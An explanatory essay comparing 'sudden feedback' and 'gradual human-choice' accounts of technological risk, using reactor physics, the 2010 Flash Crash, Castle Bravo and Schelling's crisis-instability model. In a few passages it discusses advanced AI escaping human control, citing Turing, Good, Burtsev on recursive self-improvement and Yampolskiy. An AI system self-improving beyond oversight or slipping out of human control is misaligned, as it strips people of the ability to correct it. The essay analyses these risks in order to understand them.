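# Sudden Feedback-Driven Catastrophe and Gradual Human-Choice Accounts of Technological Risk

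## What do the two accounts claim?

Technological risk is the danger that the things people build will harm them, through accident, misuse or loss of control. Writers on the gravest of these dangers, such as nuclear war, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), tend to explain them in one of two ways. On the Feedback account, a technology can escape control because its effects amplify themselves faster than people can respond. On the Human-choice account, human decisions and institutions produce the danger, and different decisions and institutions can reduce it. The Feedback account implies that people should stop a dangerous technology before the feedback starts, while the Human-choice account implies that they can usually still steer it later, if somebody has the power and the will.

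### Bill Joy and his critics

In April 2000, *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. According to Dixon (2000) in *Manifest Technology*, Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) could make humans an endangered species.

Joy's argument centred on self-replication. A bomb explodes once, and only a state can afford to build one, whereas one malicious or careless person with cheap equipment might release an engineered virus, or a molecular machine that assembles copies of itself, which could then spread without further help. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) quotes passages in which Joy wrote that the last chance to assert control was close, and that people were entering the new century "with no plan, no control,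 no brakes". He favoured having principled scientists refuse to work on such things.

John Seely Brown, then chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, answered Joy within weeks. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) argued that he looked at technology in isolation and left out the people. Their main example was nuclear power. Enthusiasts in the 1950s expected a small reactor in every home, and as late as 1974 experts forecast some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century. The actual figure was around 100. Protesters, regulators, nuclear non-proliferation treaties and worried neighbours of the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had drastically slowed the industry. Genetically modified crops met similar trouble much faster. Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds, and Aventis,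 which had earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified corn called StarLink, faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars for dealing with contaminated crops.

This is good evidence that the public can stall an industry, but weaker evidence against Joy, who feared technology that could copy itself without giving anyone a chance to stop it. Reactors cannot copy themselves. Each new plant needs a site, a permit and a great deal of money, and people can refuse to provide any of these.

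In their longer 2001 reply, Brown and Duguid took on that harder case. They argued that anything that replicates depends on its surroundings. An organism needs food and a niche without predators, a virus that kills too efficiently runs out of hosts, and the artificial replicators of the time worked only in carefully controlled conditions. People can therefore change the environment even when they cannot change the replicator itself. They have done so for centuries by washing their hands, passing sanitary codes and tracking infectious disease, and a computer user under attack can always unplug from the network. Brown and Duguid conceded that a tropical seaweed was then spreading over the sea floor off France and California, apparently from aquarium outlet pipes, and that the release of a really damaging organism would be grave. Their argument shows that people have ways to limit replication,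 but not that these will always be enough.

Brown and Duguid also drew on the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued around 1800 that population grows by multiplication and food supply only by addition. By his figures, there should have been 256 times as many people and nine times as much food by 2000. World population grew about sixfold, and farming kept up. The example works well as a warning against extrapolating a growth curve. In their first reply, Brown and Duguid also claim that Malthus helped to prevent the famine he predicted by sounding the alarm. This claim is much shakier. In their second reply, they credit rising farm productivity and the smaller families of city dwellers, neither of which depended on his warning. They say there that his alarm did encourage the harsh Poor Laws of the nineteenth century.

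Part of Brown and Duguid's reply has proved wrong. They reassured readers that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that natural language processing, which has since arrived, would always remain just out of reach. Their error doesn't vindicate Joy, but it does mean that they based some of their confidence on a technological forecast, which is the habit they were criticising.

The two sides also agreed on more than their tone suggests. Brown and Duguid describe technology and society as evolving in feedback loops, in which each drives, restrains and speeds up the other. Joy worried about positive feedback, in which a change causes more change in the same direction. His critics pointed to negative feedback, in which a change causes effects that counteract it. For example, a danger raises alarm, the alarm leads to regulation, and the regulation reduces the danger. In these terms,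 much of the disagreement is about which loop runs faster, and neither side measured the speed of either.

### The claims, step by step

Spelled out, the Feedback account has four steps.

1. The technology has an effect that produces more of the same effect.
2. Each round of change causes more than one further round, so the process multiplies until it runs out of something.
3. It multiplies faster than people can respond.
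4. By the time it runs out, the damage is catastrophic and nobody can undo it.

The historian Michael Bess (2022), in *Planet in Peril*, holds that fossil fuels, nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and AI share a potential for uncontrolled exponential growth, which sets them apart from ordinary machines. A thermostat runs on its own but does not multiply, and bacteria in a laboratory dish multiply only on the nutrients that people supply. The influenza virus of 1918 multiplied without human help and killed 50 million people. The idea that AI could grow this way is much older. Elkus (2019), in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, traces it to the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who predicted that machine intelligence might increase explosively and leave humans dominated or extinct.

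A case counts against the account if any of the four steps fails. For example, each round may cause less than one further round, so that the process dies out, or the process may reach its limit early. A nuclear explosion multiplies extremely fast, but, as Brown and Duguid note, it destroys its own fuel. This is why the damage from one bomb is limited to a city rather than a continent.

The Human-choice account also has four steps.

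1. A dangerous technology grows through many separate acts of funding, building, selling and using, and people decide on each of them.
2. Incentives and institutions shape what they decide.
3. The whole business takes long enough for warnings to appear.
4. People who heed the warnings can decide differently, and the danger then falls.

Besides Brown and Duguid, Beard and Bronson (2023) provide some of the best evidence for the gradual human-choice account in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*. President Kennedy expected perhaps 25 states to have nuclear weapons by the end of the 1970s. By some estimates, as many as 56 states have at some time been able to start a weapons programme. Ten built the weapons, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. Most governments that could have gone ahead chose not to, or began and then stopped, so it is hard to explain the outcome without considering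 their decisions.

A case would count against the Human-choice account if a warning came and people with authority tried to stop the process but it continued, or if harm followed too quickly for any warning. Elkus reports another objection, from the political theorist Langdon Winner. Winner argues that knowing who designed a technology, and for whose benefit, may reveal little about what it does once it is mature and everyone relies on it, because by then its consequences are only loosely connected to anyone's original choices.

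Both accounts are easy to protect from evidence. Defenders of the Human-choice account can find a decision behind any disaster, since somebody always chose to build the technology, but that doesn't show that anyone could have stopped the disaster in time. Their account has substance only when they can point to a decision that was still open after the warning and would have changed the result. Defenders of the Feedback account can always say that the catastrophe is still to come. Brown and Duguid add that a good warning may prompt the precautions that make it look foolish afterwards. When that happens, the absence of a disaster is poor evidence that the warning was mistaken.

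There is some systematic evidence about where people disagree on AI risk. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down what guests on one long-running podcast said about AI risk, then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments pair by pair. On existential risk, about 40 percent of the root disagreements were over what causes what, about 26 percent were over what will happen, and only 11 percent were over values. The percentages don't deserve much weight, because the guests all came from one programme and language models also sorted the disagreements, but the pattern is plausible. In one pairing, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace and whether people could recover from a serious failure.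 These two questions match steps 3 and 4 of the Feedback account almost word for word, and evidence can help answer both.

### Human control

Human control here means people's ability to do four things in time: notice a danger, decide what to do about it, act on the decision, and reverse course. These abilities can fail separately.

The first atomic test, in July 1945, shows all four at very small scale. An automatic timer ran the firing sequence, and a 25-year-old chemist, Donald Hornig, sat with his hand on the last switch that could stop it. He watched a needle to notice any sign of trouble, and he had decided beforehand to act at the least flicker, so he had almost nothing left to decide in the moment. He estimated that he could react and throw the switch in half a second. That was fast enough before the firing signal but not after it because, as Bess explains, a chain reaction splits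 trillions of atoms within microseconds, and no switch can reverse that.

In the Feedback account, people lose control because they cannot act in time or reverse what has happened, even if they see the danger clearly and agree about it completely. They may also fail to notice the danger, since a process that doubles at regular intervals looks small for most of its history. In the Human-choice account, control fails because people do not decide to act. The danger is visible and the means of reducing it exist, but the people who could use them gain by waiting, fear that a rival will not wait, or cannot agree on who should pay. Nobody orders a reversal, even though it remains possible for a long time.

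This explains why the remedies differ so much. Someone who expects action to fail will want limits set beforehand, or no technology at all, which is roughly what Joy concluded. Brown and Duguid called for new institutions, because someone who expects decision-making to fail will want to change who decides and what they stand to gain. They also remarked that delay and hesitation are no bad thing when speed is part of the problem.

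### Speed and cause are separate questions

Each account combines a claim about how fast the danger unfolds with a claim about what drives it, so the two are not quite opposites. Separating speed from cause gives four possibilities.

| | Feedback drives it | Decisions drive it |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | A nuclear chain reaction | An ordered nuclear strike |
| **Slow** | The loss of an ice sheet | A century of fossil-fuel emissions |

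The top left and bottom right are the familiar cases. The other two are an ordered nuclear strike and the loss of an ice sheet. A nuclear strike is fast, since missiles can destroy their targets within minutes, but it doesn't have to amplify itself, because leaders give an order and other people carry it out. The loss of an ice sheet is a very slow feedback loop. As the ice melts, its surface sinks into lower, warmer air, which melts more of it, and this can go on for centuries without any further human decision.

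The table sorts processes rather than whole technologies, so nuclear weapons appear in it twice. Fossil fuels could too, because Bess argues that coal made new machines possible and those machines needed more fuel, in a spiral that lasted two centuries. Millions of people made decisions throughout that spiral. Feedback and choice can be the same events seen at different scales, with each decision raising the reward for the next, and in such cases both accounts apply.

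People often argue as if "sudden feedback" and "gradual choice" were the only two categories, partly because of the best-known examples. The best-known example of feedback is the chain reaction, which is extremely fast, and that of collective failure is climate change, which is slow. Exponential growth also seems sudden to anyone who first notices it late, even if it has been under way for decades. Institutions can spend forty years building a system that lets one person start a war in a morning, but because institutions themselves are slow, people naturally assume their effects must be slow too.

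The habit leads to bad arguments. A critic shows that some danger is developing gradually and concludes that people have it under control, when it only follows that they have more time. Or somebody shows that a catastrophe would be sudden and concludes that nobody would be responsible for it. Yampolskiy's case against controllable AI, as Koçak and colleagues describe it, doesn't depend on speed. He argues that permanent safety would require hugely complex software to stay free of errors for a hundred years or more. Winner, in Elkus's account, worries about an even slower process. People come to depend on a technology step by step, each step makes the next harder to refuse, and they lose control without any sudden disaster or anyone intending harm. That worry belongs in the bottom-left box of the table, where few of the usual arguments fall.

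### Three test cases, and what "existential" means

Nuclear weapons, climate change and AI make good test cases because they test the two accounts in different ways. A nuclear weapon works by a runaway process, but a long chain of human command controls its use. The climate has its own physical feedback loops, but human activity drives the change. With AI, people disagree about whether a dangerous loop exists at all. The three also dominate public discussion. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by veterans of the wartime bomb project, sets its Doomsday Clock each year to show its estimate of how close the world is to destroying itself. According to Beard and Bronson, the clock began with nuclear weapons, formally took in climate change in 2007, and later added disruptive technologies such as AI. They also point out that a nuclear exchange could happen within minutes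 and depends on a few leaders, while climate risk builds up over years and nearly everyone contributes to it.

People often call all three existential risks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a loss of humanity's prospects from which it could never recover. Bess ranks possible harms in five levels: the destruction of a city, the ruin of large parts of a continent, a return to Stone Age conditions, human extinction, and the end of all life on the planet. The last two are existential by definition, but the first two are not if the survivors can rebuild, even if millions die. A return to Stone Age conditions is existential only if humanity could never recover. Either account may be right about how a disaster comes about even if the disaster is not existential, and someone who proves that a process can run away still has to show how much damage it would do.

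## When does a feedback run away?

The Feedback account applies only if each round of change causes a larger one, and positive feedback alone does not guarantee that. A microphone in front of a loudspeaker picks up its own amplified sound and sends it back through the amplifier. At a low volume setting, each return is fainter than the last, so a singer's voice comes out a little louder and dies away when she stops. At a slightly higher setting, each return is louder than the last, so the same loop runs away and the system howls until the amplifier reaches its maximum power.

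### The geometric series

Suppose that one unit of change causes f further units, that each of those causes f more, and so on. Here f is the reproduction number. After n rounds the total is

S = 1 + f + f² + … + fⁿ

Multiplying both sides by f and subtracting the result from the original line cancels everything except the first and last terms:

S − fS = 1 − fⁿ⁺¹, so S = (1 − fⁿ⁺¹) / (1 − f)

If f is below 1, fⁿ⁺¹ shrinks towards zero with each round, and the total approaches 1/(1 − f). If f is exactly 1, every round adds another unit and the total rises without limit. If f is above 1, every round adds more than the one before. Putting 1.1 into 1/(1 − f) gives −10, which is meaningless because a series whose terms keep growing has no finite sum.

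| f | Total after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | After 100 rounds | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 11 | 51 | 101 | none |
| 1.1 | 18.5 | 1,281 | 151,577 | none |

A feedback of 0.9 is strongly positive, but it multiplies the original push by ten and then stops. That can still do great harm, and the harm rises steeply as f approaches 1. The final total is 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. Small errors in measuring f therefore matter most when f is close to 1, which is also a problem in estimating climate feedbacks. The early rounds are also a poor guide to whether a feedback will run away. After ten rounds, the totals for 0.9 and 1.1 differ by a factor of less than three, although the first will level off at 10 and the second will keep growing as long as f stays at 1.1.

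### Neutrons

Nuclear engineers call their version of f the neutron multiplication factor, k. It is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons, and some of those split other nuclei. According to *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*, a US Department of Energy textbook, the chain reaction sustains itself only if each nucleus that splits produces, on average, at least one neutron that splits another.

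The International Atomic Energy Agency's training manual *Introduction to Water Cooled Reactor Theory with the Micro-Physics Simulator Lite Edition* (2019) follows 1,400 neutrons through one generation in a steady reactor. Fast neutrons split some extra nuclei, which raises the number to 1,540. Leakage and capture along the way reduce it to 1,340, and the fuel absorbs only 696 of these. Each neutron absorbed in the fuel yields about two new ones on average, which brings the count back to 1,400, so the reproduction number, k, is 1. Inserting rods of boron or hafnium, which absorb neutrons, lowers k below 1. A larger core loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, which raises k. The reproduction number is therefore a property of the whole arrangement rather than of uranium itself, much as Brown and Duguid argued that a replicator depends on its surroundings.

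A chain with k below 1 can still keep going if something outside feeds it. Before a reactor starts up, a trickle of neutrons from other sources enters the core, and the population settles at N = S/(1 − k), where S is now the number of source neutrons per generation. With S = 100 and k = 0.9, the core holds 1,000 neutrons. Without the source, the population would die out, so this isn't a runaway.

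The IAEA manual also works through the example of a reactor that starts at a k of 0.70, where the core multiplies its source neutrons by 3.3. Engineers measure how far a reactor is from the threshold by its reactivity, (k − 1)/k. Adding 0.15 to the reactivity raises k to 0.782 and the multiplication to 4.6. Adding another 0.15 raises k to 0.886 and the multiplication to 8.8. A third step of the same size would raise k to about 1.02, and the chain reaction would continue without a source. Anyone who judged the third step by the effects of the first two would expect another moderate rise.

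A bomb brings its fuel together so quickly and tightly that k rises far above 1. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ nuclei. If k were 2, a chain starting from one split nucleus would split that many in about 81 generations. Each generation lasts roughly ten nanoseconds (ten billionths of a second) for fast neutrons in dense metal, so the chain would take about 0.8 microseconds. Growth in a real core is less regular, and k falls as the core blows apart. But even if k were 1.1 throughout, the chain would need about 566 generations and would finish in less than six microseconds.

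The growth becomes visible only late in the chain. After 71 of the 81 generations, the chain has released less than a thousandth of its energy, and the last generation releases half.

### Doubling time and response time

The reproduction number says whether a process grows, but not how fast. That also depends on the delay, the time one cycle takes. If the delay is τ and the reproduction number is R, then

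doubling time = τ × ln 2 / ln R

The difference between an explosion and a slow spiral comes mostly from the delay per cycle. When R is 1.1, a process doubles in about 7.3 cycles, which takes 73 nanoseconds if each cycle lasts ten nanoseconds and a little over seven years if each lasts a year. Raising R to 2 makes either process only about seven times faster.

People's ability to control a feedback depends on how its doubling time compares with the time they need to notice the problem, decide what to do and act. Suppose they need an hour. A process that doubles every month grows by about 0.1 percent in that hour, while one that doubles every five minutes grows 4,096-fold. A chain reaction with ten-nanosecond generations has time for 50 million of them in the half second in which Donald Hornig hoped to throw his switch at the first atomic test.

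Early warning helps much more with slow processes. If people notice a danger when it has reached 1 percent of the level that would ruin them, they have between six and seven doublings left. That is more than six years for a process that doubles yearly and less than seven minutes for one that doubles every minute. Instruments ten times as sensitive would add 3.3 doublings, or over three years in the slow case and about 200 seconds in the fast one. For something that doubles in nanoseconds, no improvement in detection would give a person time to act.

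To stop the growth, the response must also be strong enough to bring R down to 1 or below. That takes a cut of about 9 percent if R is 1.1, and 50 percent if R is 2.

Every runaway eventually ends because it changes the conditions it depends on, but this natural limit protects people only if it arrives before the damage they fear. If each case in an epidemic initially infects two others, growth stops without intervention once half the population has had the disease and become immune, because each case then infects only one other (R = 1).

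The same distinctions apply to AI research that helps produce better AI. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) models a case in which R is above 1 but the time needed to develop each successor system limits the speed. Research later becomes difficult enough to bring R back below 1. He also shows that progress can be very fast with R below 1 if enough outside money and effort drive it, and that a process that has just passed the threshold may look quite ordinary. Rapid progress is therefore weak evidence of a runaway.

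### Why people can control a reactor

A power reactor runs with k at 1 for months, and its operators raise the power by letting k rise slightly above 1 for a while. They can do this with motors that take seconds to move the control rods because a small fraction of the neutrons arrives late.

Almost all the neutrons released when a nucleus splits come out within about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. These prompt neutrons take about a ten-thousandth of a second to slow down and enter another nucleus. Some fragments of the split nucleus are unstable and release another neutron when they decay. According to the IAEA manual, these delayed neutrons make up 0.645 percent of the total for uranium-235. The fragments that produce them have half-lives between 0.23 and 55.6 seconds, and the average delay is about 12.6 seconds.

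Weighting the two kinds by their shares gives the average length of a generation:

0.99355 × 0.0001 s + 0.00645 × 12.6 s ≈ 0.08 s

The delayed neutrons, fewer than seven in a thousand, thus make the average generation about 800 times longer. If an operator let k rise to 1.001 and all neutrons were prompt, there would be 10,000 generations a second, and the power would grow about 22,000-fold in the first second. With the delayed neutrons, the power would take between 35 and 60 seconds to double, depending on how finely the calculation models the spread of delays. The *Prompt And Delayed Neutrons Summary*, from a US Department of Energy handbook, states that nobody could control a reactor with prompt neutrons alone.

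At a k of 1.001, the prompt neutrons alone have a reproduction number of 0.99355 × 1.001, or about 0.9945. Because this is below 1, a chain of prompt neutrons always dies out. Each delayed neutron sets off a brief burst that, by the geometric series, adds up to about 183 neutrons and then stops. The reaction can grow only when delayed neutrons arrive and start new bursts, and most of them take seconds to appear.

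This protection disappears at a second threshold, a k of about 1.0065, above which the prompt neutrons alone can sustain the chain reaction. At a k of 1.01, the power doubles in about a fiftieth of a second. Raising k from 1.001 to 1.01, an increase of less than 1 percent, makes the power grow more than a thousand times faster. The reactor at Chernobyl crossed this second threshold in 1986.

The margin also changes as a reactor runs, because plutonium-239 builds up in the fuel and yields only about a third as many delayed neutrons as uranium-235. In one example in the IAEA manual, the delayed share for the whole core falls from 0.70 percent with fresh fuel to 0.54 percent at the end of the fuel's life.

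Reactors are good evidence that a self-sustaining chain reaction need not escape control. Some neutrons are released after a delay, and engineers chose to build reactors that stay within the range where this delay keeps the reaction slow enough to control. But decades of safe operation with a multiplication factor, k, between 1 and 1.0065 are very little help in estimating how much time an operator would have to react at 1.01.

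### The market crash of 6 May 2010

People can also add a delay to a loop that has none. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, in what traders call the Flash Crash. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, investigated it together. According to the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the main indices, already down over 4 percent that day, fell a further 5 to 6 percent within minutes.

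According to the regulators' account, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. The E-mini is a futures contract that lets investors bet on, or insure against, moves in the S&P 500 share index. The company used an algorithm set to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

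High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts at first, then began to sell them. Their selling raised the trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster, which gave the traders still more contracts to sell. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) calls this a "negative feedback loop", presumably because the result was bad, but technically it was positive feedback. The firms were largely passing the same contracts to one another, so the high volume did not reflect the many willing buyers that would have justified the algorithm's rule. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that they traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but bought only about 200 net.

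By 2:45:28 the orders to buy E-minis had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their level that morning. An automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the contract trades, then stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no deals until it had set a new opening price by auction. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied and soon began to climb. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its price before the plunge.

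The timing suggests that the pause broke the loop, since it began exactly when the contract hit its low for the day, according to IFM (2011), a publication for the futures industry. One recovery can't prove this, because buyers might have returned anyway at such low prices. But the fund's algorithm kept selling until 2:51 while the market rose. Its selling no longer drove prices down, as one would expect if the pause had lowered the reproduction number by giving buyers time to return.

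It is less certain that the number had ever been above 1. Under the 9 percent rule, the volume loop could sustain itself only if each contract the fund sold generated about 11 contracts of trading in the next minute, because 9 percent of 11 is roughly 1. The frantic trading at the bottom makes that possible, but it doesn't show that the whole fall worked this way. Kirilenko and colleagues give some reason to doubt it. They find that high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the three previous days, and that all the short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts net. A sale of 75,000 contracts could have overwhelmed them by its size. On this reading, feedback amplified the effect of a very large sale, as a value of 0.9 would, and the crash was not a true runaway.

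In either case, people had very little time to decide anything. The exchange's staff knew that falling prices can set off stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price drops to a certain level, and that each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. They had therefore already written a rule to halt trading for a fixed time if those orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points. Because of this rule, nobody had to recognise the crash or agree on a response while it was happening.

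The rule protected only the market it covered, and many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. Regulators introduced pauses for individual shares only after the crash. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the regulators thought a five-second pause had worked well that day but might be too short if major news were driving prices.

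Some loops leave no time for a human response once they start, as the Feedback account says, but the Human-choice account is also right that people can decide beforehand how such a loop will end. To do so, they need to know which loop to expect and have the authority to install a brake. In the markets, people could also learn from having left some shares unprotected, because prices recovered the same afternoon, but when the first failure would be irreversible, the brake has to work the first time.

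## Could nuclear weapons escape human control?

### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, American physicists planning the first atomic bomb considered whether it could kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from the failure. The explosion would heat the surrounding air far beyond any temperature then known on Earth. If nitrogen nuclei in that air fused and released enough heat to make nearby nuclei fuse too, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

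By the first test, in July 1945, the physicists were satisfied that a nuclear explosion could not ignite the atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on it beforehand. James Conant, one of the project's administrators, still briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire, because the flash lasted longer than he expected.

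Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument in a Los Alamos report in August 1946. They asked whether heated air would gain energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other strongly, so they fuse only when they collide at very high speed. The hot nuclei also collide with electrons, seven for every nitrogen nucleus, and pass energy to them. Fast electrons give off X-rays when they swerve past a nucleus, and most of these X-rays escape because air is very transparent to them. The reaction therefore loses its heat before it can ignite the next layer of air.

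When the three physicists were unsure of a number, they chose the more dangerous value. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they touched and released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) each time, about a tenth of the energy from splitting a uranium nucleus. Even so, they found that the air would lose energy faster than fusion supplied it at every temperature, so it would cool. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and just above 10 MeV, or about 116 billion degrees, losses were only 1.6 times gains.

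The inside of an exploding fission bomb is roughly a thousand times cooler than that. The fireball would also have to fill more than 1,000 cubic metres. Heating only the nuclei in that much air would take over 20 megatons of energy (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT), about a thousand times the yield of the first test. X-rays leaving so large a fireball would also hit more electrons and take more energy from them. The three physicists still wanted more research because they had few measurements. In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that the oceans could ignite only if they held 20 times as much heavy hydrogen as they do and somebody set off a 20-million-megaton bomb in them.

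The Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954 is a good reason to examine such margins closely. Nuclear Weapon Archive gives the designers' best estimate for this hydrogen bomb's yield as 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, about 40 percent of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, which neutrons turn into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers expected the rest, lithium-7, to contribute little. But The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon* explains that neutrons turned the lithium-7 into tritium as well. The extra tritium fused and released more neutrons, which made more tritium until the bomb blew itself apart. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's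 *66 years ago*.

Bravo's yield was 2.5 times the best estimate, an error larger than the smallest safety factor calculated for the atmosphere, which was 1.6. The comparison is a little unfair, because the bomb's designers were making a best estimate, while the 1946 report exaggerated the danger throughout. Still, both calculations depended on identifying every important reaction, and the Bravo designers missed one in a fuel they had chosen themselves. Their mistake made the explosion larger, but the feedback still ended with the fuel, and there is very little reason to think that a nuclear bomb's reaction could spread beyond the bomb.

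### How fear of attack can feed on itself

A more plausible runaway process involves the people who control the weapons. Two governments may both prefer peace, but if each thinks the other is about to attack, each has a reason to attack first, a problem known as crisis instability. In his 1958 RAND Corporation paper *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether such fears could multiply between two rational opponents. The version in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict* (reissued as Schelling 1980) begins with a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

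Schelling assigns each side a payoff of 1 for peace and 0 for a simultaneous attack. In a successful surprise attack, the attacker gets 0.5 and the victim gets −0.5. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **A attacks** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If both sides trust each other completely, both hold back. Schelling then adds a probability P that a side attacks even though it has decided not to, because of madness, a mistake or an accidental launch. P is the same for both sides, and both know it. If they decide to hold back, peace lasts with probability (1 − P)². The two one-sided attacks are equally likely, so each side's expected gains and losses from them cancel out, and holding back is worth (1 − P)². A side that deliberately attacks gets 0.5 unless the other happens to attack too, so attacking is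 worth 0.5 × (1 − P).

| P | Value of holding back | Value of attacking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Both hold back |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.40 | Both hold back |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.30 | Both hold back |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.20 | Both attack |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.10 | Both attack |

Each side's best choice changes at P = 0.5. Below that, each side knows the danger isn't great enough to make the other strike first, so fear of the other's fear adds no risk. Above it, attacking is the better choice for both. In this model the risk either stays at its original level or becomes a certainty, whereas Schelling had expected fear to grow step by step.

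The threshold depends on how much a side gains by attacking first. If a successful surprise attack is worth h, both sides hold back as long as P is below 1 − h. A risk of just over 10 percent is enough to start a war when h is 0.9, but the risk has to pass 90 percent when h is 0.1. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody can measure how a leader values a successful nuclear attack. They do show why leaders can tolerate some risk of accidental war if striking first would gain them almost nothing.

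Schelling does find a true feedback loop when he adds warning systems to his analysis. A warning system can miss a real attack, or it can raise a false alarm that leads its owner to attack by mistake. A more sensitive system is less likely to make the first error and more likely to make the second. If one government thinks the danger has risen, it may make its system more sensitive. That raises the chance that it will attack by mistake, which gives the other government a reason to make its own system more sensitive.

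Whether the danger levels off depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose each extra percentage point of danger from one side leads the other to add 0.6 of a point. Each full round of reactions then multiplies the change by 0.36, so the reactions fade after the initial increase has grown to about 1.6 times its original size. If each side adds 1.2 points instead, a full round multiplies the change by 1.44 and the danger keeps rising. This multiplier is the same reproduction number that governs a chain reaction, but here it depends on government policy.

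Both sides would be safer with less sensitive systems, but Schelling doubts that they could enforce an agreement to adopt them, because neither can see how long the other would wait to be sure it was under attack. He therefore recommends weapons that can survive an attack. By his arithmetic, 200 safe bombers may be worth as much as 2,000 of which only a tenth would survive. A government with safe weapons can wait before responding, and its enemy gains little by attacking first. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, he argues that such forces also reduce the danger from false alarms. He even suggests that a country might pay to improve its enemy's warning system, because the enemy's mistakes could kill the country's own people.

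### Launch on warning

Missile submarines come close to Schelling's ideal because they are very hard for an enemy to find. Missiles in fixed silos are much easier to find. A government that fears losing them can plan to fire them after its satellites and radars indicate an attack but before the incoming warheads land. Strategists call this launch on warning, and both the United States and Russia keep the ability to do it.

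An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the two countries, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take 10 to 15. In that time, officers have to detect the launch, check it, reach the leader and explain the options, and crews have to receive the order and fire. By usual estimates, the leader has ten minutes or less to decide, and nobody can recall a missile after launch.

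Launch on warning is partly an answer to crisis instability, because a government that can fire its missiles before losing them has less reason to strike first. But it makes a false alarm far more dangerous. The four parts of human control must all happen within half an hour, and the last, reversing course, is impossible after launch.

### Four close calls

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small practice charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Their crews didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's crew had lost contact with Moscow, the air was hot and foul, and some of the men thought war had begun. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer aboard, the captain ordered the torpedo made ready, and Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer, persuaded him to surface instead. Other Soviet veterans dispute that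 the captain came so close to firing.

The danger grew because the sailors mistook a signal for an attack and had no way to ask anyone. If Orlov is right, Arkhipov stopped it, but luck mattered a good deal because he happened to be aboard that one of the four such submarines. The wider crisis is better evidence for the Human-choice account. That same day, a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow. President Kennedy held back the retaliation his advisers had planned, and he and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, reached a deal the next day. The two leaders had almost two weeks to resolve the crisis, compared with hours at most for the men in the submarine.

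On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a huge Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Because several command posts received the same false picture, the alarm spread quickly. Missile crews went on alert, fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Officers checked directly with the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles, and ended the alert after about six minutes. This case supports the Human-choice account best, because people had arranged for a second source of evidence and knew to use it. But a faulty computer chip caused more false alarms in June 1980, so removing one cause of the problem had not made the system reliable.

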